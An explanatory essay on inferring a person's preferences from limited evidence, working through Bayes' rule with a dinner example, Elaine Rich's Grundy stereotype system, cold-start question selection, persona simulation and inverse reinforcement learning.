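# Estimating what a particular person prefers from limited evidence, and using the estimate to make suggestions

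## Evidence, prior estimates and objections

Preference estimation means using incomplete evidence to estimate what a particular person wants. A waiter does it when a stranger asks what is good tonight, and so does a shop that recommends books or a robot that tidies a kitchen. All of them have to offer something before they know what the person wants, often because much of the evidence only arrives after they make an offer.

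Jameson (2008), in *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, calls software user-adaptive if it collects information about an individual, builds a model of that person and uses the model to decide how to behave. The person may not notice this happening. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes that the chatbot ChatGPT had stored about its users, from data donated by 80 people. They found that ChatGPT had stored 96% of the notes without being asked to. (They identified requests by searching for words like "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some, but hardly enough to explain such a high figure.) About half the notes held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure.

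### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about what a person prefers comes in roughly five kinds: the groups they belong to, what they choose, what they say, how they react, and what they let pass without comment.

At first, group membership is often the only evidence of what a person prefers. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) starts a new user off with patterns from a whole population, such as that people who like one thing tend to like another. The danger is treating this person as like the others when they are not. Very young children seem to make an extreme version of this mistake, treating everyone as like themselves. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, discuss an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik in which an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand for food. Only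 12.5% of the 14-month-olds gave the adult broccoli. The rest gave crackers, which they liked themselves. Among 18-month-olds, 69% gave broccoli. The younger group had only eight children, so the exact figure means little, but the contrast is large.

Choices have the advantage of being evidence about the person rather than the group, but they are informative only relative to what was on offer. Three- and four-year-olds already understand this. Lucas and colleagues also describe a study in which a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box and children then picked the toy that Squirrel liked, in two trials. When the box held only red discs, children picked the disc 0.96 times out of two on average. When red discs made up only 18% of the box, they picked it 1.67 times. Similarly, a meat-free order at a restaurant with no meat on the menu doesn't show that the person prefers meat-free food.

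People also choose things they would rather not have chosen. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value. An observer can misread even a simple act because, as Jameson points out, someone may or may not have read a web page that stayed open for four minutes.

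Asking people what they prefer avoids some of this, and a statement can cover more situations than a single choice. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), an agent books flights on request and treats each request as evidence of what the traveller cares about in general, such as price or carrier. But *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes the standard worries that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of the question may sway them. Honest answers can also mislead when speaker and listener mean different things by a word. *A US‐Based Epidemiological Analysis Reveals Large Discordance* (Storz, Huber and Koeder, 2026) found that half of the Americans who called themselves vegetarian in a 2007–2010 national survey reported eating meat or fish on at least one of two days. *The Netherlands Cohort Study* found that half of self-described Dutch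 vegetarians also reported eating meat, though only about as much as people who eat it one day a week. Presumably many of these people used "vegetarian" to mean "nearly vegetarian".

Reactions, such as a grimace, a plate sent back or a hand pushing the robot's arm away, are also evidence of what a person prefers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a person who switches a robot off reveals more than a wish for it to stop now, since they could have let it carry on and preferred not to. But the cause of a reaction is usually unclear. A diner may send back a stew because of the meat, the salt or the temperature. Praise and blame are also hard to interpret because people give them relative to what they expected, according to earlier experiments cited by Jeon and colleagues, so an assistant that usually performs badly gets praised for a mediocre performance.

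Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the prompt for a language model that grades users' replies gives simply moving on as an example of positive feedback. That interpretation is sometimes right. *Bsmooth* (2016), on clearing up ambiguous search terms, reported a "laziness" gap of only about 5% between explicit answers and defaults that were left unchanged. But a guest at dinner has more reasons to keep quiet than a worker on a set task. People may also be silent because they never had occasion to speak. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulated a robot that enters a room where a woman, Alice, has been walking about. It finds an intact vase in her path, infers that she took care not to break it, and walks around it. When they moved the vase to a spot that Alice would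 never have passed, the robot learned nothing from finding it intact and walked straight through it.

### Prior estimate, likelihood model, posterior

Combining such different kinds of evidence requires keeping track of several probabilities. A *prior estimate* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to a person's possible preferences before it sees the next piece of evidence. A prior estimate based on what other people prefer is a *population prior*. The *likelihood model* is the agent's assumption about how probable each act or statement is, given each possible preference. The *posterior* is the set of probabilities that the agent assigns to those preferences after taking the evidence into account.

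Bayes' rule gets from the prior estimate to the posterior. Take each possible preference, multiply its prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that preference were the true one, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols, for a preference *h* and evidence *e*:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior estimate, P(e | h) comes from the likelihood model and P(h | e) is the posterior. P(e) is the sum of P(e | h) × P(h) over every preference the agent considers. No amount of evidence will give any probability to a preference the agent doesn't consider.

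An assistant can apply the rule repeatedly, with each posterior becoming the next prior estimate. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-round task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the traveller wanted. The traveller gives departure time, duration, stops and price one of five weights each, so there are at most 625 possible preferences. An ideal assistant uses the rule to update the probability of each preference after every round. A small language model from 2024 picked the same flight as the ideal assistant about a third of the time, no better than chance. After training on the ideal assistant's recommendations, it agreed 84% of the time. The system in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) leaves the inference entirely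 to a language model, with no explicit likelihood or posterior. This is convenient, but the guesses are hard to audit because nobody has specified how probable the evidence would be under each alternative.

For choices, the usual likelihood model treats people as *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, and a parameter, β, sets how often they err. If u(a) is the value of option *a* to the person, then

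P(choose a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b))

where the sum runs over all the options *b* on offer. At β = 0 the person picks at random. At β = 1 they pick an option over a single rival worth one unit less 73% of the time, at β = 3 about 95% of the time, and as β grows the errors disappear. Lucas and colleagues explain the squirrel results with this formula, which economists have long used for consumer choices. Jeon and colleagues stretch it to cover corrections, instructions and the off switch, by treating each as a choice from a set of options that the agent may have to guess. They are frank about the risk. An agent that guesses the set wrongly may draw worse conclusions, and one with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse account of what they want than a designer could have written by hand.

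### The dinner example

Suppose an assistant suggests dishes to someone it has just started working for. 10% of people are vegetarian and always order meat-free dishes, and everyone else orders them 30% of the time. The person orders a meat-free dish at two dinners in a row.

For "vegetarian", the prior probability times the probability of the two orders is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. For "not vegetarian" it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. The total is 0.181, so the posterior probability of "vegetarian" is 0.1/0.181, or 55%. Further orders work the same way:

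| Meat-free orders in a row | Vegetarian | Not vegetarian | Probability of "vegetarian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.081 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0243 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.00729 | 93% |

After the second dinner, when the probability of "vegetarian" is 55%, the person might remark, "I'm not vegetarian." We assume that vegetarians would say this 2% of the time, perhaps as a joke or to avoid a fuss, and others 98% of the time. The two products become 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and 0.081 × 0.98 = 0.079, and the probability of "vegetarian" falls to about 2.5%. The remark outweighs the two dinner orders because we assume it is 49 times as likely to come from a non-vegetarian, while the orders together are only about 11 times as likely to come from a vegetarian.

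In the American survey, Storz and colleagues found that 2.2% of people called themselves vegetarian, 4% reported no meat or fish on either of two days, and 1.1% did both. So only about 27% of the people with two meat-free days considered themselves vegetarian, compared with 55% in the example. The example's figure is higher mainly because it starts from a prior estimate of 10% rather than 2.2%. Two whole days without meat are, if anything, stronger evidence than two orders.

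The survey also casts doubt on multiplying by 0.3 each time, which assumes that a non-vegetarian's orders are independent of one another. Among people who did not call themselves vegetarian, about 3% had two meat-free days, roughly twice what independent days would produce. Some meat-eaters just don't eat much meat, and the example leaves them out. As a result, after the remark, the assistant would estimate about a 32% chance that the person's next dinner order will be meat-free, even though both orders so far have been. This is a small case of a *misspecified model*, one whose possible explanations do not include the true one. It is also a reason to suspect that 93% after four orders is too confident, which is a problem of *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the estimates prove right.

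### Three kinds of objection

"I'm not vegetarian" is one kind of objection, and it is easy to confuse with two others that call for different responses.

If the assistant suggests mushroom risotto and the person says "I don't want that", the refusal is evidence about their taste for risotto and mushrooms. If vegetarians decline the dish as often as other people do, the estimated probability that the person is vegetarian should stay at 55%.

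People may object that an inference about them is false. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what software could infer about them from their own chat histories, and collected ratings of 215 inferences. Participants rated 22 as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The software had inferred a habit from one woman's single request, and she wanted to be able to tell it, "I only asked you one time." She was objecting partly to the conclusion and partly to how little evidence it rested on. An assistant that infers a person's preferences from two dinners is open to the same complaint.

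"Don't draw conclusions about me from this" is a different objection, since the person making it may well be vegetarian. In the same study, participants rated 15 inferences as accurate but uncomfortable. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. These shares are probably higher than they would be for inferences in general, because the software picked about half of the inferences for being sensitive, though average comfort was still 4 out of 5. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory (what the user has told the system) from inference (what the system concludes beyond that). A diner might be happy for the assistant to remember two orders but not want it to draw conclusions about their diet.

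Bayes' rule doesn't naturally account for this last objection. An agent could treat the objection as evidence, for instance that she is vegetarian, but then it would be making the kind of inference she asked it not to make. Ignoring her objection can also make the estimate less reliable. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) analyses people who know that an observer is reading their choices and who care what the observer concludes. Without further assumptions about how they value privacy, any behaviour is consistent with any preferences over the things they choose between. For example, if a diner orders a steak to keep her diet private, the assistant learns nothing about her diet from the order.

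A bare "no" could be any of the three, and sometimes the only way to find out is to ask.

### Five views

People who work on the problem disagree about where an estimate should come from and what should be able to overturn it. The main positions are these:

- Start from what similar people prefer, and adjust as evidence about the individual comes in.
- Read the person's own behaviour, on the assumption that people mostly choose what they want.
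- Let the person's own word decide, whatever their group or their past choices suggest.
- Add explicit assumptions about how people fall short of their own preferences, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, in the summary that *Recognising the importance of preference change* gives, that without normative assumptions observation cannot reveal both how rational someone is and what they prefer.
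- Doubt that the person has a settled preference at all before someone asks the question.

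## Starting from what similar people prefer

In *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979), the computer scientist Elaine Rich argued that a computer should place a new person among similar people, assume that the person shares their tastes, and correct that assumption as evidence comes in. She compared this to how a librarian responds to a request for books about China. A small child and a scholar of Eastern thought should get different books, and a good librarian can often tell them apart before either says anything else.

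This works because people's traits cluster. In *Users are individuals* (1983), Rich explains that one cause can produce several traits, and one trait can lead to another, as when wealth leads to travel. Learning one fact about a person therefore reveals a little about many of their other traits. Asking about every trait would take a long questionnaire, which few people will complete to get a book recommendation. Rich also doubts the answers would be reliable, citing psychologists who found that people describe themselves by whatever sets them apart from those around them at the time.

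Some of the best recent evidence for population priors comes from chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. The researchers had trained one version of a small language model on everyone's pooled ratings, and another that also learned an adjustment for each person. Participants talked to both versions and the original model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the individual version 5.8 points above. About three-quarters of the individual version's improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like.

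That share is probably too high. Participants favoured longer replies, which both trained versions gave, and correcting for length reduced the pooled version's advantage much more than the individual version's. The pooled version also treats everyone alike, so its success is little evidence about priors for particular groups. A fourth version was given a written description of each participant, with either demographics alone or demographics and a summary of their preferences. It scored 3.6 points below the original, mainly because its replies were shorter. The experiment is better evidence for starting from what people in general prefer than for starting from what people of the same age or sex prefer.

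### How Grundy built its estimates

Rich's own program, Grundy, suggested novels. It asked new users for a few words that described them and used those words to activate *stereotypes*, by which Rich meant clusters of traits that often occur together.

Each stereotype is a list of attributes, each with a value and a rating. The values for most simple attributes run from −5 to 5. The ratings express confidence and run from 0 to 1000. The SPORTS-PERSON stereotype, for example, gives "thrill" a value of 5 with a rating of 700, and "romance" a value of −5 with a rating of 500.

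The events that activate a stereotype, called *triggers*, also have ratings. A user who reports not watching television activates the NON-TV-PERSON stereotype, which predicts that the user is educated and serious. This trigger's rating is 800 rather than 1000 because, as Rich notes, the user may just be unable to afford a television.

Every new user also activates a stereotype called ANY-PERSON. It supplies moderate values for nearly everything, with ratings so low that almost any specific information replaces them. It is also meant to keep Grundy from suggesting something offensive before it has information about what the reader will tolerate.

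Stereotypes often disagree. For attributes on a simple scale, Grundy takes an average weighted by the ratings:

value = Σ (rating × predicted value) / Σ rating

If one stereotype predicts −5 with a rating of 800 and another predicts 3 with a rating of 400, the combined value is about −2.3. Rich includes Grundy's model of a woman who had called herself a feminist and an intellectual. The FEMINIST stereotype alone predicted a piety of −5 with a rating of 800. After Grundy combined it with two others, the value was −3 and the rating was only 423 because the stereotypes disagreed.

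Bayes' rule keeps a separate probability for each possibility, while averaging merges them into one estimate that may fit neither. In the dinner example, the assistant gives a 55% probability to "vegetarian" after two meat-free orders. An average of the two possibilities would describe somebody who eats a moderate amount of meat, and we may already know that this description is wrong.

Finally, Grundy records which stereotypes or inferences each value in its model of a user came from, as a justification for that value. This is very useful when a user rejects a suggestion.

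### What Grundy did with a rejection

Rich gives a sample conversation with a user called John Greene. Grundy activated the MAN stereotype because of his first name, and so predicted that he would like fast plots and dislike romance. He described himself with words that included "Jewish" and "eccentric". Grundy inferred from "Jewish" that he was politically liberal and interested in religious ideas.

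Its first suggestion was *Earth Angels* by Susan Cahill, a novel about a girl who sets out to become a nun and backs out a few days before her final vows. Greene said it didn't sound good.

Grundy then asked about its reasons for choosing the book, one at a time. It started with the least certain ones, but also took into account how often each kind of reason tends to be the problem. Greene had no complaint about the depth of the characters, the amount of romance or the politics. The fourth question was whether the relationship of man to God interested him, and he said no. Grundy replaced its inference with his answer and stopped asking, since Rich wanted it to ask as few questions as possible. It then used "eccentric" to suggest *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which he had already read and liked, and *The Crying of Lot 49*, which he thought sounded good.

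This is still a sensible way to handle a refusal, because the stored justifications let Grundy identify which inference to drop and keep the rest. But the search covers only reasons represented in the system. Rich's example is a reader who dislikes a book because the main character reminds her of her dentist. Grundy would ask its questions, find nothing and stop, or perhaps settle on a reason that was true but irrelevant to her refusal.

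An answer like Greene's also changed the stereotypes themselves. When a user contradicts a prediction, the prediction may be wrong, the trigger may be wrong, or both may be fine and the user an exception. Grundy couldn't tell which, so it lowered the ratings of both. It also moved the predicted value towards the new evidence:

new value = (k × old value + value suggested by the evidence) / (k + 1)

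where k is a constant. Over the course of Rich's test, the MAN stereotype's taste for suspense and fast plots fell considerably. The men who used Grundy were all university faculty or graduate students, so what it had learned about was male academics.

A constant k is crude, as Rich admits. Ideally, each new observation would count for less as observations accumulate, but that requires storing the amount of evidence behind every prediction, which Rich thought would take too many resources. As a compromise, Rich proposed using the rating to represent both how common a trait is in a group and how much evidence supports that figure. But the two can differ. If there is plenty of evidence that half of a group has one trait and only a little that 80% has another, the second prediction still gets the higher rating.

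The difference matters for the dinner example, which starts from a 10% chance that a person is vegetarian. If that figure comes from one vegetarian among ten people, meeting another vegetarian should raise it to 2/11, or 18%. If it comes from 1,000 among 10,000, it should hardly change, so an agent needs to store the number of people as well as the percentage to update it correctly.

### The test with 23 users

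Twenty-three people tried Grundy. They said that 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%) sounded good. At the end of each conversation, Grundy also offered books picked at random, and 54 of those 114 (47%) sounded good.

This large difference overstates how well Grundy estimated its users' tastes. People were judging short descriptions of books that they mostly hadn't read. When Grundy used its model to choose a book, it also used the model to choose which features of the book to mention, whereas for the random books it mentioned random features. Some of the gap may therefore come from more appealing descriptions rather than better choices of books.

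Randomly chosen books are also an easy baseline to beat. Rich did not test the stereotypes against the natural alternative, a single good default such as recommending the same well-liked literary novels to everybody. That might have done very well, since so many of the users were academics.

Stereotypes can mislead even when they agree. In the test, Grundy predicted that ten users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth was definitely not interested, despite fitting three stereotypes (SCIENTIST, ARTIST and CONTEMPLATIVE) that all predicted interest. Grundy's confidence rating rises when several stereotypes agree. That is reasonable if they are independent evidence, but a few words of self-description can easily trigger three overlapping stereotypes at once. The dinner example has the same weakness, because repeated orders may not be independent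 evidence either.

### Pep

Rich wrote Grundy's original stereotypes from intuition. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns the clusters from data. The system, Pep (Preference Elicitation with Priors), helps an assistant decide how to answer a question for someone it knows nothing about. A user might care about 20 to 30 things in an answer, such as tone or level of detail, but the typical user cares about only two to four. Pep may ask five questions to find out which.

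The work starts offline, before any new user arrives. Pep studies complete profiles, which record everything that each of many users prefers, and learns which preferences go together. In the version that is easiest to follow, it sorts users into hidden types and learns P(v | c, z), the probability that a user of type *z* gives answer *v* when asked about criterion *c*. (All of these probabilities also depend on the task, which is left out here for brevity.)

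When a new user arrives, Pep starts with a prior probability for each type. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update these to P(z | answers), the probability of each type given the answers so far.

To choose a question, it can work out how much each possible one would be expected to reduce its doubt about the user's type. This is the *information gain*:

gain(c) = entropy of z now − expected entropy of z after the answer to c

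Entropy measures doubt. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty.

After the last question, Pep predicts all the preferences it never asked about, by averaging over the types:

P(v | c, answers) = Σ P(v | c, z) × P(z | answers)

A language model then writes an answer to suit the predicted profile.

The dinner example is a small case of this, with "vegetarian" and "not vegetarian" as the types. After two meat-free orders, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and the entropy is 0.99 bits, close to the maximum. If both types answer truthfully 98% of the time, asking whether the person is vegetarian has an expected gain of 0.85 bits. Watching one more order has an expected gain of 0.50 bits, and asking about spicy food has none if vegetarians like it as much as everyone else does. The last formula gives a 69% chance that the next order will be meat-free, and the person's answer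 about being vegetarian would change that figure too.

For their main results, Bose and colleagues used a version without types, because it predicted better. It estimates each preference by linear regression:

v_c = β_c · z + ε

Here *z* is a list of the answers so far, the weights β_c determine how much each answer shifts the prediction for criterion *c*, and ε is random error. Pep learns the weights offline. The whole system has about 10,000 parameters.

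Bose and colleagues scored the final answers from 0, for an answer that ignores the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with full knowledge of them. Pep averaged 80.8% across medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask good questions, averaged 68.5%. Reinforcement learning is difficult here because the model gets a single score at the end of a conversation, which doesn't show which questions helped. On the mathematics problems, the trained model ended up asking every user the same questions, whatever they answered.

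A third method asked no questions and wrote for the average user. It scored about 75.5%, higher than reinforcement learning and only five points below Pep. So the population prior accounts for most of Pep's success, and the five questions close between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining gap.

Choosing questions carefully helps even less. Five adaptively chosen questions closed 24% of that gap, and five random ones closed 21%. Information gain was the best selection rule on only one of the four sets of problems; on the others, asking about whatever was most uncertain worked better. But when Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations between preferences, asking questions hardly improved on the average, so Pep's benefit comes mostly from using each answer to predict preferences it doesn't ask about.

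All of these users were simulated. A language model played each one from a list of preferences, with instructions to answer briefly and consistently, so nobody misunderstood a question or changed their mind. Even so, 29% of attempts to elicit preferences on the same benchmark, PrefDisco, made the answer worse than a generic one. For statistical reasons, Bose and colleagues also removed any preference that three or fewer users held, so the test provides little evidence about people with very unusual preferences, for whom a population prior is most likely to fail.

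### Learning from simulated populations

Complete profiles of real people are expensive to collect, so some researchers simulate the population as well. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 play 1,000 people whose demographics were based on US census statistics. Each persona got a week of activities, and an assistant repeatedly offered help that the persona accepted or criticised. The researchers then trained a small model on about 100,000 of these examples to learn when and how people like to be helped. In tests that also used simulated users, the model chose correctly between speaking up and staying quiet 14% of the time before training and 82% afterwards.

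Almost all the improvement in the prior came from the first 100 personas. Going from 100 to 1,000 made timing slightly worse, perhaps because the extra personas mostly repeated earlier ones. The results also depended heavily on which model simulated the users. The timing score was 88% with GPT-4.1, 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B. Part of what the small model learned seems to be specific to how GPT-4.1 simulates people.

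Xuan and colleagues also showed pairs of replies to 34 real people, who preferred the personalised one in 62% of comparisons. But those replies were personalised for invented personas rather than the participants, so this result mostly shows that the replies seemed sensible in general. The participants' comments are more informative. People tended to care about the same things, such as timing and being asked before the assistant acts, but wanted different things within each. This suggests using a population prior to decide what to ask about, but being more careful about using it to guess the answers.

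A more basic worry about using language models as a source of population priors is that they exaggerate how much groups differ. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographics of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for real Americans and 60–69% for the models.

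Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a simple lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics, and no model beat it. On American attitudes, the table was right 59% of the time and the best model tied with it. On values across 63 countries, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. Stronger models have come out since, but in the study the larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. The models got only a list of demographics, and richer personas might do better.

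*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed personas produced much the same preferences as featureless ones, so a model can also underuse the information it has about a person. The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may be part of the problem. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that models trained this way play users who are predictable, cooperative and tidy writers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without this training behave more like real users. For now, where a plain table of survey answers exists, it looks like a safer source for a prior estimate than a language model's impression of a group.

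### The charge of stereotyping

Even when a population prior is accurate, the errors it causes fall on atypical people. Suppose two vegetarians order the same meals, but one belongs to a group in which 10% of people are vegetarian and the other to a group in which 1% are. After two meat-free dinners, the assistant gives the first a 55% chance of being vegetarian and the second a 10% chance. The second has to order meat-free food four times to reach 55%. Until then the assistant will keep suggesting steak, yet by the usual standards it is working correctly, because its probabilities are right on average across the group.

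With food, this is an annoyance. Bose and colleagues give a more serious example: two people ask an assistant what to do about a headache. A marathon runner with a race tomorrow wants ibuprofen. A pregnant woman has to avoid it, so an answer written for the average person could harm her. If she doesn't know to avoid it, she has no reason to mention her pregnancy.

Early guesses can also shape the evidence that comes later. Rich noticed this in Grundy. The program gave no special weight to its first inferences, but they determined which books it suggested and which questions it asked, so they had more influence than later ones. If an assistant assumes that someone eats meat and books a steakhouse with no vegetarian dishes, their order won't show whether they are vegetarian, and the assistant's estimate of the chance that they are will stay at 10%.

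Pep has a subtler form of the problem. In one of its sample conversations, a user rejects a conversational tone, and Pep uses its remaining questions to ask about formal definitions, structure, coverage and precise language. That worked well for this user, but someone who dislikes a conversational tone and loves jokes would get the same questions, which wouldn't reveal that they love jokes.

The usual reply is that such priors should be weak and that better evidence should quickly override them. Rich designed for this by giving ANY-PERSON very low ratings, and suggests that a user's direct answers should take priority over inferences from behaviour, and those inferences over stereotypes. In the dinner example, too, a single remark overturned the estimate.

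In actual language models, what users say about themselves doesn't always override stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) wrote conversations in which a user states, for example, their gender and then asks about hobbies or food that people associate with a different group. They measured the models' assumptions about the user partly with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. All three of the small models they tested sometimes switched to the stereotyped gender despite what the user had said. They could push the assumption back towards the stated identity by using the probe to adjust the models' internal activity, but a user would have no way of knowing that this correction was needed.

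A prior can also mislead by being too weak. Suppose the assistant starts at 50% instead of 10%, to be fair to vegetarians. After two meat-free orders, it would put the probability that the person is vegetarian at 92%, when only 55% of people with those orders are. This helps vegetarians, but many meat-eaters get vegetarian suggestions they don't want. A prior should be no stronger than the real differences between groups, which rules out the caricatures that Chen and colleagues found. Weakening it further moves the errors from one set of people to another.

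People may object to these inferences even when they are accurate. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the acceptability of different methods out of 100. Methods that learn from what users deliberately tell a system averaged 74, while methods that infer things about users from sources such as demographics or chat history averaged 53.

It seems better to leave the probabilities unchanged and be careful about how the assistant acts on them. This was the second purpose of ANY-PERSON, which limited what Grundy would suggest to a stranger, however likely the stranger was to enjoy it. For the dinner, the assistant could book a restaurant that serves both steak and good vegetarian food. A meat-eater would lose very little, and the assistant could learn from what the person chooses to order.

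## Inferring preferences from a person's own behaviour

A vegetarian in a group with few vegetarians has to order several meat-free dinners before that evidence outweighs a population prior. Those dinners are the best evidence about her, and many researchers would base the estimate mainly on such behaviour. Providing this evidence takes no extra effort from her, since she was going to eat anyway. Behaviour can also reveal preferences that people couldn't put into words. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, gives the example of driving. It is very hard to write down how a car should trade off distance from other cars against arriving on time, but a driver can demonstrate it.

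### Running choices backwards

*Inverse planning* infers what someone wants from what they do. An observer assumes some link between preferences and choices, works out how likely the observed behaviour would be under each possible preference, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each preference. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes this as an account of how people understand each other. Their earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), used it to infer the goals of simple figures on a screen and to predict how the figures would move when the obstacles changed.

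Researchers usually link preferences to choices with the noisily rational formula, in which the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(βu). Here u is the option's value to the person, and a higher β means fewer errors. β therefore determines how strongly a single choice counts as evidence of what the person prefers.

Suppose a menu has one meat dish and one meat-free dish. In the dinner example, people who aren't vegetarian order a meat-free dish 30% of the time. At β = 1, the formula gives this figure if they value the meat dish 0.85 units more. Now suppose the values stay the same but people make fewer errors, with β = 3. We also assume that vegetarians never order meat at either value of β.

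| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-vegetarian orders meat-free | 30% | 7% |
| Probability of "vegetarian" after one meat-free order | 27% | 60% |
| Probability of "vegetarian" after two | 55% | 95% |

Both columns use the same prior estimate of 10% and the same behaviour. But after one order, an assistant that assumes β = 1 should still guess that the person eats meat, while one that assumes β = 3 should guess that the person is vegetarian.

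Assuming that people never make errors also makes it impossible to infer how strong their preferences are. Someone who never erred would order steak every time, whether they liked it slightly more than risotto or far more, so their orders would reveal only the ranking. If they sometimes err, the frequency of their errors also reveals the strength of the preference, provided β is known from elsewhere, because the formula depends only on β × u. In simulations in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot learned best when it assumed an intermediate amount of noise.

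### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most behaviour is a series of actions, and some of them make sense only because of later ones. For example, someone who walks away from the stove may be going to fetch a pan. In reinforcement learning, a program is given a *reward function*, a rule that scores situations and actions, and learns behaviour that earns a high total score. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from observed behaviour.

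Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. If ξ* is the path that the person took, then any candidate reward function *r* has to satisfy

r(ξ*) ≥ r(ξ) for every other path ξ that the person could have taken.

Far too many functions pass this test. Even a function that gives zero to everything passes, because it makes all paths equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the next best alternative by as much as possible. This method produces a single answer but no estimate of how much to trust it.

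*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses Bayes' rule to give every candidate a probability instead of choosing one. The likelihood comes from the noisily rational formula, applied to actions and their long-run consequences. The prior can come from a population, so the estimate can draw on both the person's behaviour and what similar people want. Approaches that favour one or the other differ mostly in how quickly the person's behaviour should outweigh the prior.

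When no more evidence is coming, the robot does best by scoring each option under every candidate set of preferences, weighting the scores by each candidate's probability, and choosing the option with the highest average. Unlike Grundy's averaging of traits, this doesn't lead to a compromise such as a dish with a little meat in it, which scores badly if the person is vegetarian and not especially well if they love steak.

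### When the person knows that the robot is learning

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people behave as if no robot were there. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is now better known as an *assistance game*. A person and a robot both act and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior probabilities of its possible values. Nobody has to instruct the person to teach or the robot to learn, since both benefit when the robot understands θ.

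In one example, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The robot starts by treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It watches the person make two items, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49, so staples are very slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, so the person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

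More generally, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92 × (1 − θ), so one of each is better than two staples whenever θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, it is better than two paperclips whenever θ is below 51/92. One of each is therefore the best choice when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

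Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot did better afterwards when the person chose the demonstration to teach it. In one example, the ordinary demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other good spot.

It is less clear that real people teach like this. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states that the person's best action generally depends on what the robot currently believes, and that its game assumes the person can work this out. A diner doesn't know how likely an assistant thinks it is that she is vegetarian. Milli compared robots that assume people are teaching with robots that assume people are just pursuing what they want. The second assumption proved more robust, both in a mathematical analysis of games with shared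 rewards and in experiments with human data. Presumably a robot that expects to be taught infers preferences from details that the person didn't mean as lessons. An assistant should probably assume that someone who orders fish wants fish, unless it has reason to believe that she is demonstrating something.

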